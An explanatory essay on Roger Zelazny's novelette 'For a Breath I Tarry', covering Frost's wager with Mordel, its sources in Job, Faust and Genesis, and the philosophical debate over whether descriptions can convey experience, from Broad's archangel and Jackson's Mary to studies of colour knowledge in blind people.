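# Frost's quest to become Man in Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry"

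## What is the story, and what do Frost and Mordel wager?

"For a Breath I Tarry" is a science fiction novelette by the American writer Roger Zelazny, first published in a British magazine in March 1966. On an Earth without people, machines still carry out the last orders people gave them. One machine, Frost, grows curious about his extinct makers, reads everything they left behind, and finally tries to become one of them. The story uses "Man" to mean both humanity and any single human being.

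Zelazny (1937–1995) wrote "For a Breath I Tarry" while working for the US Social Security Administration, which he left in 1969. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Zelazny, Roger* treats him as a leading figure of the American New Wave, the 1960s writers who turned science fiction from the hard sciences towards psychology, language and, especially in his case, myth. He won the Hugo Award for best novel twice in that decade.

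The magazine was *New Worlds*, then edited by Michael Moorcock. *Fantastic* published the story in the United States in September 1966, and Donald Wollheim and Terry Carr included it in their anthology *World's Best Science Fiction: 1967*, according to Worlds Without End's page on *For a Breath I Tarry*. It was nominated for a Hugo in 1967 but did not win. The index Author Wars, under *For a Breath I Tarry*, lists it as a nomination below the cutoff for the Nebula, the award that science fiction writers give one another. The headnote to a 1967 printing of Zelazny's *For a Breath I Tarry* fairly calls it "strange, fascinating, sad and amusing". Its humor tends to surprise readers who know the story only from summaries.

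Zelazny's own note on the story is in *Power & Light*, the second volume of his collected stories, which NESFA Press published in 2009. *A Few Words from Roger Zelazny, Part Five* (Krulik, 2016) quotes him as saying in 1989 that he had "often thought of doing a story" in which a robot turns by stages into a human being, or a human being into a robot. Oddly, he did not mention that he had published something very like it twenty-three years before. He said he was interested in where the human ends and the machine begins.

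### An order with a word missing

Before humanity died out, it put a machine called Solcom into orbit with the power to rebuild the world. It buried a second machine, Divcom, deep underground to take over if war damaged Solcom. A stray atomic missile damaged Solcom, and Divcom activated. Solcom then repaired itself and went on working.

Divcom maintains that any damage to Solcom automatically handed command to the backup. Solcom reads the directive as meaning "irreparable damage". The order as the narrator reports it doesn't include the word "irreparable", but the reading is understandable because people build a backup for when the original stops working, and Solcom had not stopped. Divcom's reading therefore fits the order's wording, while Solcom's is a reasonable guess at its purpose. Only Man, who gave the order, could settle the matter, and Man is extinct. Divcom half admits this, saying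 that if there were a Man it would ask Him to show Solcom the error. Solcom replies that it will accept defeat only by logic, but it concedes little by this, since it also announces "I am logic".

The two therefore fight for thousands of years, though with little hostility. Neither can strike at the other directly. Solcom had a long head start in building machines, so Divcom sends out robots that overpower Solcom's workers and install new circuits in them. Each side also builds, and tears down what the other has built. At one point Frost and Mordel, Divcom's travelling servant, exchange news of the latest demolitions (the beginnings of two cities on one side, four bridges on the other), then argue about whether one of the bridges had been in the right place. The building serves no one, and when Frost finally asks Solcom what the plan is for, Solcom can answer only that Man ordered it.

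Solcom made Frost different by accident, building him during a solar flare that had driven it more or less mad for thirty-six hours. It could not find out afterwards what the difference was, because nobody could analyse his sealed circuits without destroying them. He worked perfectly, so Solcom gave him a name and a personal pronoun and put him in charge of the northern hemisphere. The Beta-Machine runs the southern one. Frost is a silver-blue cube, forty feet on a side, and he sits at the North Pole for ten thousand years, "aware of every snowflake that fell".

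Frost's duties fill only a few hours of each day, but he has what the narrator calls an unaccountable imperative to function at full capacity at all times. Nobody has told him how to use the remaining hours, and since he has "never been ordered not to have a hobby", he acquires one. It begins when his digging robots turn up some primitive knives and carved tusks in the Arctic. Frost notices that these objects are useful and yet "somehow extending beyond pure function", and he wants to know about whoever made them. In a century of searching, he finds part of a symphony, seventeen buttons, several bathtubs and half a toilet seat. When he asks Solcom about the nature of Man, Solcom tells him that the tool does not describe the designer, and that he has no need to know more.

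### The terms

Then Mordel, who is about four feet high and shaped like a turret on a barbell, rolls up across the ice with a book called *Human Physiology*. Ninety years later he comes back with a history of the world and A. E. Housman's poems. He and Frost begin to argue about whether a machine can know what a Man knew. Mordel holds up a piece of ice and says that Frost can measure it in every respect and still never know that it is cold. Frost says that with enough data he will find a way. Mordel is sure Frost won't, but offers to help him try.

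The help is generous. Frost may read the Library of Man, meaning all the human books that survive, which Divcom holds. Mordel will guide him to the places and works that once delighted people, and will get him anything else he wants, "excepting Manhood itself". In return Mordel asks for Frost. He is to leave the Pole, go down under the Earth and put all his powers at Divcom's service for as long as he continues to function. (Frost does not know what a price is, and Mordel has to show him *Principles of Economics* before the negotiation can go on.)

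Mordel first suggests a time limit of one century. Frost refuses this and every longer limit Mordel offers, up to a millennium, because he will not bargain over time. Instead, he proposes to study everything Mordel brings and either achieve Manhood or admit that it cannot be done. If he admits this, he will belong to Divcom, but if he succeeds, Divcom will have no claim on him because it has no power over a Man.

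Mordel immediately objects that Frost could fail and never admit it. Frost replies that knowing he has failed will count as admitting it. He cannot stop himself from reasoning, so if failure is the right conclusion he will reach it, and Mordel may inspect him every half-century or so to see whether he has. Mordel accepts, and Frost writes the pact on a plate of collapsed copper. Solcom has heard all of it but makes no comment, which Frost takes as permission, as he does elsewhere in the story.

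The contract defines losing with some care but barely defines winning. Neither party asks what would count as having become a Man, or who would judge. Losing depends on what Frost believes, and he may be wrong. He would owe his service if he despaired when success was within reach, but would owe nothing if he kept hoping forever in a hopeless cause. Mordel's inspections guard against Frost lying about what he believes, but not against his being mistaken. Zelazny never explains how Mordel can inspect circuits that nobody can analyse; presumably he can read Frost's conclusion without seeing how Frost reached it. The lack of a test for success matters at the end, when the assembled machines have to decide whether Frost has won while Frost himself insists that he has lost.

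The bargain also changes Frost's goal from knowing the nature of Man to *being* a Man. In the argument over the ice, Frost claims that he could come to know cold. Mordel retorts that all the data in the universe will not make him a Man, and Frost tells Mordel he is wrong. Neither of them remarks on this change, and much of the story's philosophy depends on it.

### Job, Faust, Genesis and Housman

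*For a Breath I Tarry* (2018), from Robotics Through Science Fiction, calls Zelazny's story "the robot version of Job, Faust, the last temptation of Christ, and Genesis". Zelazny had a practical reason for drawing on old stories in those years. In an interview given a few months before his death and printed in the magazine Phlogiston, he said that he had set out to read ten books in each science he knew too little about, and meanwhile wrote fiction based on mythology to keep the cheques coming.

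The story takes its frame from the Book of Job. In the first chapter of Job, Satan comes before God from "going to and fro in the earth", God asks whether he has considered "my servant Job", and the two agree to test the man. Divcom's robots also go to and fro in the Earth, and the first quarrel between the two great machines breaks off with Solcom asking, "Do you know my servant Frost ...?" Job never learns of the wager over him, and Frost, who knows about his own bargain, doesn't know that Solcom and Divcom have one too, though he guesses that Solcom's long silence is a kind of waiting. Solcom mentions its agreement with Divcom only in the last scene, and Zelazny never gives the terms.

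The bargain is modeled on that of Faust, the scholar who makes a deal with the devil. Christopher Kovacs, who annotated Zelazny's collected stories, names *Faust* among the works that specifically influenced Zelazny in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Dr. Christopher S. Kovacs and Warren Lapine* (2018), and NESFA Press prints the story in the same volume as a tale called "The Salvation of Faust" and a poem called "Faust Before Twelve". The story seems to draw on two famous versions. In Christopher Marlowe's Elizabethan play, Faustus sells his soul for a fixed term of twenty-four years, and Mordel keeps offering this sort of contract. Kovacs also lists Elizabethan theatre among the influences. Frost holds out for the sort of contract in Goethe's version, which has no fixed date. Goethe's Faust will be lost if he ever asks a passing moment to stay because it is so lovely, so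 his fate depends on his state of mind.

The states are opposites, however, because Faust would lose by becoming content and Frost would lose by giving up. Mordel therefore has to supply all the help he promised and hope that it discourages Frost. Goethe's own prologue borrows from Job, when the Lord asks the devil whether he knows Faust and calls Faust "my servant". Zelazny's line could come from either book, but the names Frost and Faust are so close that it is hard to believe he had only the Bible in mind.

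The echoes of Genesis are more scattered. Frost carves a statue for six days and looks at it on the seventh. When he hesitates to enter the southern hemisphere without permission, Mordel asks whether anyone ever ordered him not to, much as the serpent asks Eve what God really said. Unlike Eve, Frost was given no such order, and when Solcom later rebukes him, saying that "the forbidden is implied in the imperative", he answers that it is not stated. Solcom is again arguing from what an instruction must have meant, as it did in the quarrel about "irreparable", but this time its own best machine insists on the literal wording.

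The title comes from a poem in Housman's *A Shropshire Lad* (1896), one of the first three books that Mordel brings. The speaker is made of stuff that the winds have blown together and will soon scatter. While he stays "for a breath", he asks someone to take his hand and tell him what is in their heart. Frost, a forty-foot cube, scans the poem and cannot say why the lines rhyme. He does not use it until the last page, when he recites it to Beta.

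Critics have written more about Zelazny's use of myth in general than about the particular myths in this story. Yoke's *What a Piece of Work Is a Man* (1982) discusses the mechanical gods in Zelazny's fiction. According to Rockwood's 2023 review, *Roger Zelazny, by F. Brett Cox*, Cox's book counts classical myth as a template for science fiction among Zelazny's recurrent concerns and describes a long debate over whether he was fully in control of his materials. He looks firmly in control in this story, since Job accounts for Solcom's silence and Faust for the shape of the contract. The SF Encyclopedia reports a more general argument that, because the hero's journey in myth always ends in a return, science fiction that retells a myth quietly mocks the idea of a breakthrough. Frost fits that reading fairly well, since the most advanced machine on Earth works for centuries to achieve a body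 like those of the people who built the first machines.

### Three things in one word

When Frost says that he wants to comprehend Man, he could mean several things, and the rhymes in Housman help separate them. Mordel tells him that the lines rhyme because it pleased Man to order them so. Frost now knows something about what humans do and want, and with enough books he could predict which rhymes they would like. But he does not know what that pleasure feels like. A third sense of comprehending Man is caring about what humans care about, since Frost could know both of these things and still not mind if every poem on Earth were lost.

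A person can know what others want, know what their experiences are like, or care about them, without doing all three. A confidence trickster knows what his victims want, and probably what it is like to want it, but does not care about them. Someone born unable to feel pain can still care a great deal about other people's pain. The word "Manhood" in the wager covers all three, and neither Frost nor Mordel distinguishes between them.

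The same distinction matters for the AI systems that people now build. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, mostly text that people wrote, so it is roughly in Frost's position after Mordel had shown him the last of the books. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. The system has to know what people want and have something that functions as caring about it. It is much less obvious that it also has to know what human experience is like, and Mordel, with his example of the piece of ice, would say that no machine could know this.

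## What does Frost try, and what does each attempt give him?

Frost spends about three centuries trying to become a Man. He reads what people wrote, builds senses like theirs, tries to make art, and finally grows a human body. Each attempt starts from his guess about what the last one lacked. He keeps what each one gave him, so by the time he has a body he has also read every surviving book, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether the body or the reading explains what he does next.

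### The books

The reading takes a little over a century, so Frost would have run out of time if he had accepted Mordel's first offer of a century. Mordel brings well over half a million volumes, 100 to 150 a week, turns the pages in front of Frost's scanner and takes the books away. Frost complains that Divcom could transmit the contents, and decides that Divcom is hiding its location. When the books run out, he is surprised that there are so few, because many of them have bibliographies listing works he hasn't seen. The films and tapes, which he can't play at more than twice natural speed, take another six months. Mordel then brings objects, including hairbrushes, a football, an automatic rifle, a doorknob and the tops of several Mason jars.

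Frost learns a great deal of language from all this, and how people used it. When Beta later asks him what "sorry" means, he explains that it is a figure of speech showing that he is kindly disposed and bears no animosity. The definition is fair, and he had just used the word correctly. On another occasion, after driving him out of the southern hemisphere, Beta sends a short message saying that it would not have done so without orders. Frost decides "upon a human reply" and answers "Thank you". Zelazny doesn't show whether Frost meant it or had just looked it up.

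Frost finds nothing he recognises as a feeling. Five years after the last delivery, Mordel returns to ask whether Frost will finish processing soon, and Frost asks him to define "soon". Mordel says nothing for a week, then calls him a fool and leaves. More than a year later, Frost summons him, melts himself out of ten thousand years of ice, and flies off, carrying Mordel in a compartment, to see the places that once delighted people.

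### Two sets of eyes

Frost and Mordel land near the sea in California, among redwoods. Frost has to ask what "those large plants" are. Although he must have read thousands of descriptions of grass by then, he says it is as he thought only after Mordel tells him that the green ones are grass.

Frost builds himself eyes and equipment for hearing, smelling and tasting as a Man would. When Mordel asks what he perceives, he answers, "Everything I did before," but "within a more limited range", because his existing instruments are far better. After watching a sunset, he describes it as "Like a sunrise, in reverse."

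Frost suggests that perhaps no beauty remains after so long, and Mordel objects that beauty isn't supposed to get used up. Frost wonders whether his first emotions are too weak to detect. When asked how he feels, he says that he tests out at a normal level of function. The answer is funny, but he does have a problem, because he is looking for something he has never had and doesn't know how it would register. Mordel later asks how he will recognise it, and Frost says that it will be different from anything else he has ever known. That turns out to be a better answer than it sounds, though it would fit many things besides beauty.

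While they are still in California, they meet the Ancient Ore-Crusher, an enormous broken machine with bones sticking out of it. Solcom built it to dig and crush ore, and one day it scooped up the last Man on Earth and could not stop its hammer in time, because its movements lag behind its orders. Solcom condemned it to carry the bones forever and tell its story to every machine it meets, rather like Coleridge's Ancient Mariner. Because it carries a Man, its words have the force of a Man's, so every machine must stop and listen. Even Frost cannot speak to it until it has finished and gone.

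Then he tears out his new ears and nose and smashes his eyes. "I am not yet a Man," he says. "That one would have known me if I were."

The wager included no test for success, but Frost supplies one here, apparently without noticing. He assumes that a machine made to serve people would recognise a person, though he doesn't say how it would do so.

Frost's next set of senses has organic and semi-organic parts. He uses them to observe a sunrise at the Grand Canyon, the Carlsbad Caverns, Niagara Falls and the orchards of Ohio, and concludes that his sensory input is now as varied as a Man's was, "but the results are not the same". Mordel points out that many animals had senses equivalent to Man's without being Men, so whatever Frost lacks must lie in what happens to the signals after they arrive.

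### Shapes and pigments

Frost reasons that art moved people too, perhaps more than nature did. Mordel directs him to Bright Defile, a city high in the Andes where the last people gathered, hoping to outlive the collapse of civilisation. Frost examines the paintings and statues in its well-preserved art gallery, records the brushwork and the types of stone, and finds "nothing there but shapes and pigments". Beta has orders from Solcom to keep everyone out, and hundreds of mechanical spiders arrive to net him in steel webs. He escapes only because Divcom cuts off their power. Solcom then forbids him to enter the South again.

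Frost tries making art because he has read that it produces catharsis, pride in achievement, love and satisfaction. He spends six days carving a bent old woman who covers her look of horror with her hands. Mordel recognises it as an excellent copy of a statue in the gallery, and tells him that a work of art is only a work of art the first time. Frost therefore carves something new, a plain stone cube that he says is a statue of himself. Mordel says that exactly replicating an object in another medium isn't art either, and Frost asks what qualifies Mordel to judge art.

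For his third try, Frost paints a lake with trees behind it, letting a random pattern change some of the colours and sizes. Using eight arms, he finishes in less than two hours. The trees are blue and tower like mountains, the lake is pale vermilion, and the sky turns orange lower down, as though the trees were on fire. Mordel studies the painting for a long while and cannot say whether it is art.

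Mordel questions how Frost chose what to paint. He says that human artists portrayed what they found significant "in relation to the human condition", and that only someone with experience of that condition can know what is significant in that way. If he is right, art cannot be a route to Manhood, since Frost would have to be a Man before he could make any. Frost says that this argument has a flaw and that he will find it, but the story never reports that he does. He also admits that he felt nothing while painting or afterwards, although he took up art in order to feel something.

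After Frost leaves, Mordel carries the abandoned canvas underground. Divcom evaluates it for nearly a century and concludes that it is definitely not art. Solcom agrees, though the two agree on almost nothing else. "I could have saved them both the trouble," says Frost, who had judged the canvas by whether he felt anything. Divcom and Solcom have no more experience of the human condition than he has, and they will soon be judging Frost himself.

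### Seventeen corpses

Mordel unintentionally gives Frost the idea for the last attempt. He had said that Frost could never know cold because the sensation depends on human physiology. Frost eventually treats this as a description of what he needs to build, and reminds Mordel of it when he explains the project. He might have had the idea sooner, since he had spent ninety years alone with *Human Physiology*.

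Frost spends years designing equipment and has a laboratory built in South Carolina. He then searches beneath the polar ice for several decades until he finds twelve men and five women who froze to death there. Solcom, which has not spoken to him since Bright Defile, makes him recite the directive on dead humans. It requires their immediate burial in the nearest burial area, in coffins of a set design. Frost first ships the bodies to his laboratory and takes out whatever cells he can revive. He then buries the rest as the directive requires, except for the delay.

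He grows embryos from these cells, and eventually hundreds of "blank-brained" human bodies. Zelazny doesn't address whether he should. When Beta tells him that becoming a Man is impossible, he transmits a picture of what is in the tank and says, "That is me," adding that he is "waiting to be born."

Frost plans to map what he calls the matrix of his awareness and transmit it into the nervous system of one of the bodies. Zelazny gives no further technical detail. After five minutes the equipment will return Frost to his own circuits so that he can evaluate the experience. He is still treating Manhood as something to sample and analyse, as he treated the sunset. When Beta asks what he will do if he succeeds, he says that he doesn't know and that he will "just" be a Man.

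### "I fear"

Divcom's machines surround the laboratory to collect Frost when he fails, and Solcom sends its own army. Solcom forbids the experiment, but the transfer has already begun.

The man on the table moves his arms and legs and opens his eyes. He tries to stand but can't balance. He gurgles, screams, falls off the table, curls into a ball and cries. Mordel asks whether he is injured, tells him not to cry, and asks what his orders are. The man says two words, "I" and "fear", then covers his eyes and lies there panting, much like the old woman whose statue Frost had copied. When the five minutes are up, he lies still, as if in a coma.

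Back in his own circuits, Frost tells Mordel to go away. Solcom asks whether he succeeded, and Frost says that he failed, that it cannot be done and is too much. Divcom immediately claims him, but Solcom insists on finishing its questions and asks what was too much. "Light," Frost says. "Noise. Odors." He says that nothing was measurable, and that there was something else he cannot name. He says that nothing matters, including the rebuilding, the Earth and himself.

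Solcom observes that only a Man can know fear. Beta asks whether anything but a Man can know despair. Divcom orders its machines to bring Frost to it, but they will not touch him. Mordel, who has spent three centuries waiting for Frost to lose, says without hesitating that Frost is a Man, because Frost spoke to him through human lips and knows fear and despair, "which are immeasurable".

The judges' reasoning is poor. None of them has ever been afraid, so none can know that fear belongs only to Man, and animals such as hares feel it too. Frost's fear is a sign that he felt something, but not that the feeling was human. The words "I fear" alone are not even a sign of feeling, because Frost had read the whole Library of Man and could have said them at any time in the past two centuries. His screaming is better evidence, and so is the fact that "I fear" makes no sense as an answer to Mordel,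 who had asked for orders.

The despair is stranger evidence, because Frost expresses it after he has left the human body. If only a Man can despair, then Frost is now a Man even as a forty-foot cube, and a Man doesn't need a human nervous system. Perhaps five minutes with one changed him permanently. But the judges don't consider that a machine might also say nothing matters if it had worked on a single problem for three hundred years and decided there was no solution.

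They also believe Frost when he says he is afraid, but not when he says he has failed. They have some reason for this, since people usually know whether they are frightened but often misunderstand what the fear means. Beta's diagnosis is that Frost "has experienced birth-trauma and withdrawn", and a newborn doesn't know that it is human. This leaves Frost with no way to convince them that he failed, because the more desperately he denies being a Man, the more he sounds like one to them. The contract doesn't settle the question, because by its terms he may have lost and won at the same time.

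No one pays attention to the best evidence. Frost now complains of receiving too much, after complaining that his artificial senses gave him less than he had before. He had expected a human feeling to be unlike anything he had known, and he has come back with something he cannot name.

Solcom and Divcom are still unsure when the Ore-Crusher arrives and begins its story. "Go away!" Frost tells it. "Go crush ore!" It halts and, after its usual lag, opens its compartment, sets down the bones it has carried for more than ten thousand years, and leaves. Its obedience convinces everyone but Frost. This is the test he named in California, and he passes it while speaking as a cube, so the Ore-Crusher cannot be responding to a human shape.

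Nobody knows exactly what triggers the imperative to obey Man, but it is evidently quite easy to trigger, since machines had been obeying the Ore-Crusher itself because it had a skeleton on board. The scene shows that machines will now treat Frost as a Man, but it doesn't prove that he is one.

Frost begs them not to put him back. Divcom objects that if he really is a Man, they cannot violate his order. Beta replies that if he is a Man, they must protect his life and keep it within his body. They therefore overrule him while recognising his authority. Frost asks Mordel whether he has no pity. "No," says Mordel, who is already at the controls, "I only know measurement," and then he adds, "And duty."

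### What he knew before he had a body

Just before the transfer, after Solcom has failed to explain what the rebuilding is for, Frost tells it that people wanted the Earth rebuilt so that their species could live there. He asks, "What good is a house with no one to live in it?"

At this point Frost has never been in a human body. The inference isn't hard, but Solcom has carried out the order for thousands of years without making it. Frost seems to have got it from the books, with some help from watching how machines behave around the Ore-Crusher. Of the three things that comprehending Man might mean, he already has a fair share of the first, knowing what people do and want. It is less clear that he cares about it, since he passes the time blowing up bridges while he waits for Mordel to come and witness the transfer.

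Frost also seems to have feelings of some kind well before the machines decide that he must. He is "eager" for the books and complains about the delivery. He explores the Arctic only because he wishes to. He smashes his eyes, though calmly removing them would have served the same purpose. Mordel loses his temper, and Beta, given a few new words, cries "Frost! Frost!" and calls them an open field.

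Some of this may be only a manner of speaking, since it is hard to write dialogue for machines without giving them moods. But the solar flare had also made Frost different from the start. If he really was eager and frustrated at the Pole, the judges were already wrong to believe that only a Man can feel such things. The body would then have given him feeling of a new kind or strength, which he could no longer keep at a distance.

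### Frost as a Man

Frost stays in the laboratory for six months, learning to walk, talk, dress and eat. He "did not know measurement as once he had," and Mordel had told him at the outset that not knowing measurement was what set Man apart. He can no longer hear Solcom and Divcom, so they have to speak to him through Mordel.

Solcom and Divcom ask Frost which of them is the rightful controller of the Earth. Frost laughs and says "Both of you, and neither", adding that only a Man can appreciate how both can be right and both wrong. He then gives them a new order rather than ruling on what the old one meant by damage. They are to stop tearing down each other's work, and Solcom will run the North, which was Frost's old job, while Divcom runs the South. Each answers "Yes, Frost", which ends the war.

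The settlement is sensible, but the machines would have obeyed a foolish one just as promptly. Frost has power over them because they believe he is a Man, and he could have misused it. The only benefit to himself that he mentions is that he will be happy if they maintain their hemispheres well.

Then he asks for Beta, who has read everything he has read, has never had a body, and followed his reactions at the trial better than anyone else there. He recites the opening of Housman's poem, and Beta supplies the lines about taking the speaker's hand. "Your Pole is cold," Frost says, "and I am lonely." Mordel had said that Frost could never know cold. Frost has never been to Beta's Pole, so he must be imagining its cold, as anyone might. Beta has no hands, so Frost asks, "Would you like a couple?" and Beta says yes.

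Frost tells Beta to come to Bright Defile, from which Beta once had to expel him. A monument there bears the words that Judgment Day cannot be put off. Frost repeats them exactly in the 1967 anthology printing, but in another text of the story he softens them to say that it cannot be "delayed for overlong". After ten thousand years at the Pole, he now has a body that will presumably die. Zelazny first calls Beta "her" in the story's last line.

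## Is Mordel right that no description can convey human experience?

Mordel's argument contains several claims, some much better than others. He may still seem to have been right about books and measurements, and wrong only about what Frost would try next, because Frost needed a human body before he could call Beta's Pole cold in the way he does.

### The argument over the ice

When Mordel says that Frost can't know the ice is cold, Frost answers that "cold" is a relative term. Mordel agrees and says it is relative to Man. Frost then proposes to learn the temperature below which people call a thing cold.

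That point would be harder to find than he expects. John Locke noticed in 1690 that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. Metal also feels colder than wood at the same temperature. Frost could allow for all of this and predict every shiver, but Mordel's reply would still apply. Frost would only "possess another measurement", which would make him aware that the sensation exists but would not let him feel it.

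Mordel argues that description can't convey human experience because Man's perceptions produced feelings, which produced other feelings, until his state of mind was far from whatever had set it off. Only a Man can follow that progression, Mordel says, and "there is no formula for a feeling". He calls a machine a Man turned inside out because it can describe every detail of a process but can't experience it.

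Frost says, "If a thing exists, it is knowable," and adds that otherwise the laws of logic are false. This argument is weak, because the laws of logic don't imply that anyone can find out everything. Even if the principle is true, it doesn't help Frost, because what cold feels like could be knowable only to those who get cold, and he needs it to be knowable from data.

Mordel makes three claims: describing an experience to someone doesn't give them the experience, someone who has never had human experiences can't understand human life or art, and only a human body can supply those experiences. He states the second outright only later, when he discusses Frost's painting.

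### An archangel, a Martian, a bat and Mary

Philosophers have often made Mordel's point about description by imagining someone who knows nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* collects many of these cases ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the coldness of cold). In 1925 C. D. Broad described an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who can see the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but he could not predict its smell "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself".

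In Herbert Feigl's 1958 version, a Martian without compassion or piety watches people commemorate an armistice. Feigl supposes that the Martian can predict everything they will do and say. But he isn't familiar with the feelings involved, so he can't imagine what the ceremony is like for them. Frost is much like this Martian when he explains to Beta what "sorry" means.

Broad and Feigl both wrote before Zelazny's story appeared in 1966, and the two most famous versions of the argument came after it. There is no evidence that Zelazny had read the earlier philosophers or that the later ones had read him. Mordel's example of the ice closely resembles Broad's example of ammonia, but people have arrived at the idea separately many times.

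Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that we could know all the objective facts about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like to perceive with it. He thought that nobody yet understood how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true, but he didn't conclude that it was false.

In 1982, Frank Jackson argued that not all information is physical. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she learns all the physical information about human colour vision. When she comes out and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns something, even though she already had all the physical information. In a 2022 survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what seeing red is like.

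A real scientist, Knut Nordby, was in something like her position. He was a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and saw no colours at all. He wrote that his thorough theoretical knowledge didn't help him understand what colours really are. But like everyone else, he didn't know everything physical about colour.

The encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument* notes that Jackson carefully distinguished his argument from Nagel's. Jackson argued that physical information leaves out a property of someone's experience. If we learned what that property was, he said, we would know more about the person but still not know what *being* that person is like. Mordel conflates the two points when he moves from knowing cold to being a Man, since Frost could know exactly how cold felt and still not be a Man.

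Frost also has people's accounts of their own experience, which Jackson withholds from Mary. Her information is physical, and though it covers brains and behaviour, it leaves out any description that depends on knowing how colours look. Frost can read Housman, and the Library of Man is full of people trying to tell one another what things felt like. The argument over the ice is about measurement, and Mordel never explains why these descriptions should fail too. Broad's archangel could at least learn from someone else that ammonia smells.

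### What Mary gains

David Lewis, a well-known critic of Jackson's argument, accepted that Mary gains something when she leaves the room but denied that it was information. He thought she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. "It isn't knowing-that. It's knowing-how," he wrote. Similarly, someone who learns to ride a bicycle may learn no new fact about bicycles.

Earl Conee objected with the case of Martha, who is very good at imagining shades that lie between ones she has seen. Once told that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, she is able to imagine it, but Conee says she doesn't know what it looks like until she does. He also described a person who can't imagine colours at all, but who surely knows what green is like while staring at something green. If he is right, being able to imagine a colour is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what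 it looks like.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most physicalists prefer to say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John, and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he remembers who he is, he learns where he himself is, although this adds no new fact about where anyone is.

Jackson later changed his mind as well, and by the late 1990s he had accepted physicalism. One reason was that his earlier view implied that the felt redness of red has no effects, even on what people say about it. He came to think of experience as a way of representing the world. On this view, Mary enters a new state of this kind and gains abilities like those Lewis described, but it only seems to her that she has discovered a further fact.

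None of this weakens Mordel's claim much, because the claim isn't about whether the universe is wholly physical. Frost is still missing something, whether it is a fact, an ability or a new way of knowing an old fact. To refute Mordel's claim about description, someone would have to show that Mary could get whatever is missing without leaving her room.

### RoboMary

Daniel Dennett thinks she could. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005) he replaces Mary with RoboMary, a standard Mark 19 robot. Her cameras are black and white, but the rest of her hardware is equipped for colour. She learns everything about how Mark 19s process colour and writes software that fills in the missing values, so that a ripe banana registers as yellow. She checks her results against those of other Mark 19s and corrects any errors. When engineers finally fit her with colour cameras, she notices nothing new and has to check that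 they are there.

To answer the objection that RoboMary has simply given herself the experience, Dennett locks her colour system so that it can hold only shades of grey. She then builds a complete model of herself, without the lock, in spare memory. She looks at a tomato, records the state that her locked system puts her in, and compares it with the state that the tomato puts the model in. Then she adjusts herself to match the model's final state. Dennett says this is the state that an experience of red would have left her in, not the experience itself, and that from then on she knows what red is like.

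In *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), Michael Beaton replied that Dennett's reasoning is flawed and that the dispute concerns the core of functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in the system. For a functionalist, RoboMary has nothing left to learn once her states play the right roles. Others can accept every step of Dennett's argument and still ask whether she knows what red is like or only behaves as if she did.

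Even if Dennett is right, RoboMary doesn't refute Mordel, because she succeeds by using the description to change herself, which is different from understanding it. She also starts with nearly all the machinery of colour vision and is working out how a robot exactly like her would respond. Frost at the Pole has no machinery for feeling cold. Reading *Human Physiology* won't give it to him, though he might learn from it what to build.

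Mordel's claim that describing an experience doesn't supply it therefore looks sound, at least for a reader who stays as he is. Frost spends two centuries trying to understand human experience without changing himself before he gives up that approach.

### Caesar and the bananas

Mordel has a much weaker case when he says that without human experience Frost can't understand human life or art. Frost claims to see a flaw in Mordel's argument about the painting but never names it. One flaw is that Mordel has no experience of the human condition either. When Frost questions his premise, Mordel says it must be correct, "for it is what human artists have said of it". His argument that nobody can understand art from the records therefore relies on something important he learned about art from them.

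The sociologist Max Weber rejected the general form of Mordel's claim. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in the early 1920s, he repeated the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. He thought that being able to relive someone's experience makes our understanding surer, but that we can often interpret an action without this by working out what the person was trying to do.

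This is of limited help to Frost, because Weber was writing for human readers. A historian who has never crossed the Rubicon has still felt ambition and fear. Weber said that we understand emotions such as envy and anger more easily the more prone we are to them, and that when we can't share a feeling, we may only be able to understand intellectually what it leads people to do. Frost would be limited to that intellectual understanding for every human feeling.

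People born blind make a better test, because they have to learn about colour almost entirely from what others say. Locke didn't expect them to learn much this way. In *Aligning sensations*, Spence and Di Stefano (2026) trace to him the story of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount that Locke also supposed a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing yellow was their texture.

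Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this in a 2021 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. In the first, participants gave the usual colours of 54 objects and said whether two objects of the same kind would probably be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely of two books.

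The researchers then invented an island whose people had unfamiliar objects, including green gems used for power. Participants learned the colour of one object and guessed whether the next of its kind would have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgements. In the last experiment, both groups gave similar explanations for why things have the colours they do. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see.

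Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way as sighted people* (2021) adds that some blind participants thought polar bears were black so that they could absorb heat. They were wrong about the fur, but their reasoning was sensible, and a polar bear's skin is black. Mordel might have predicted the reverse, that someone who relied on descriptions would learn the facts without understanding them. Bedny similarly said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* (2021) that conversation is better at conveying a deep understanding of colour than arbitrary facts about it.

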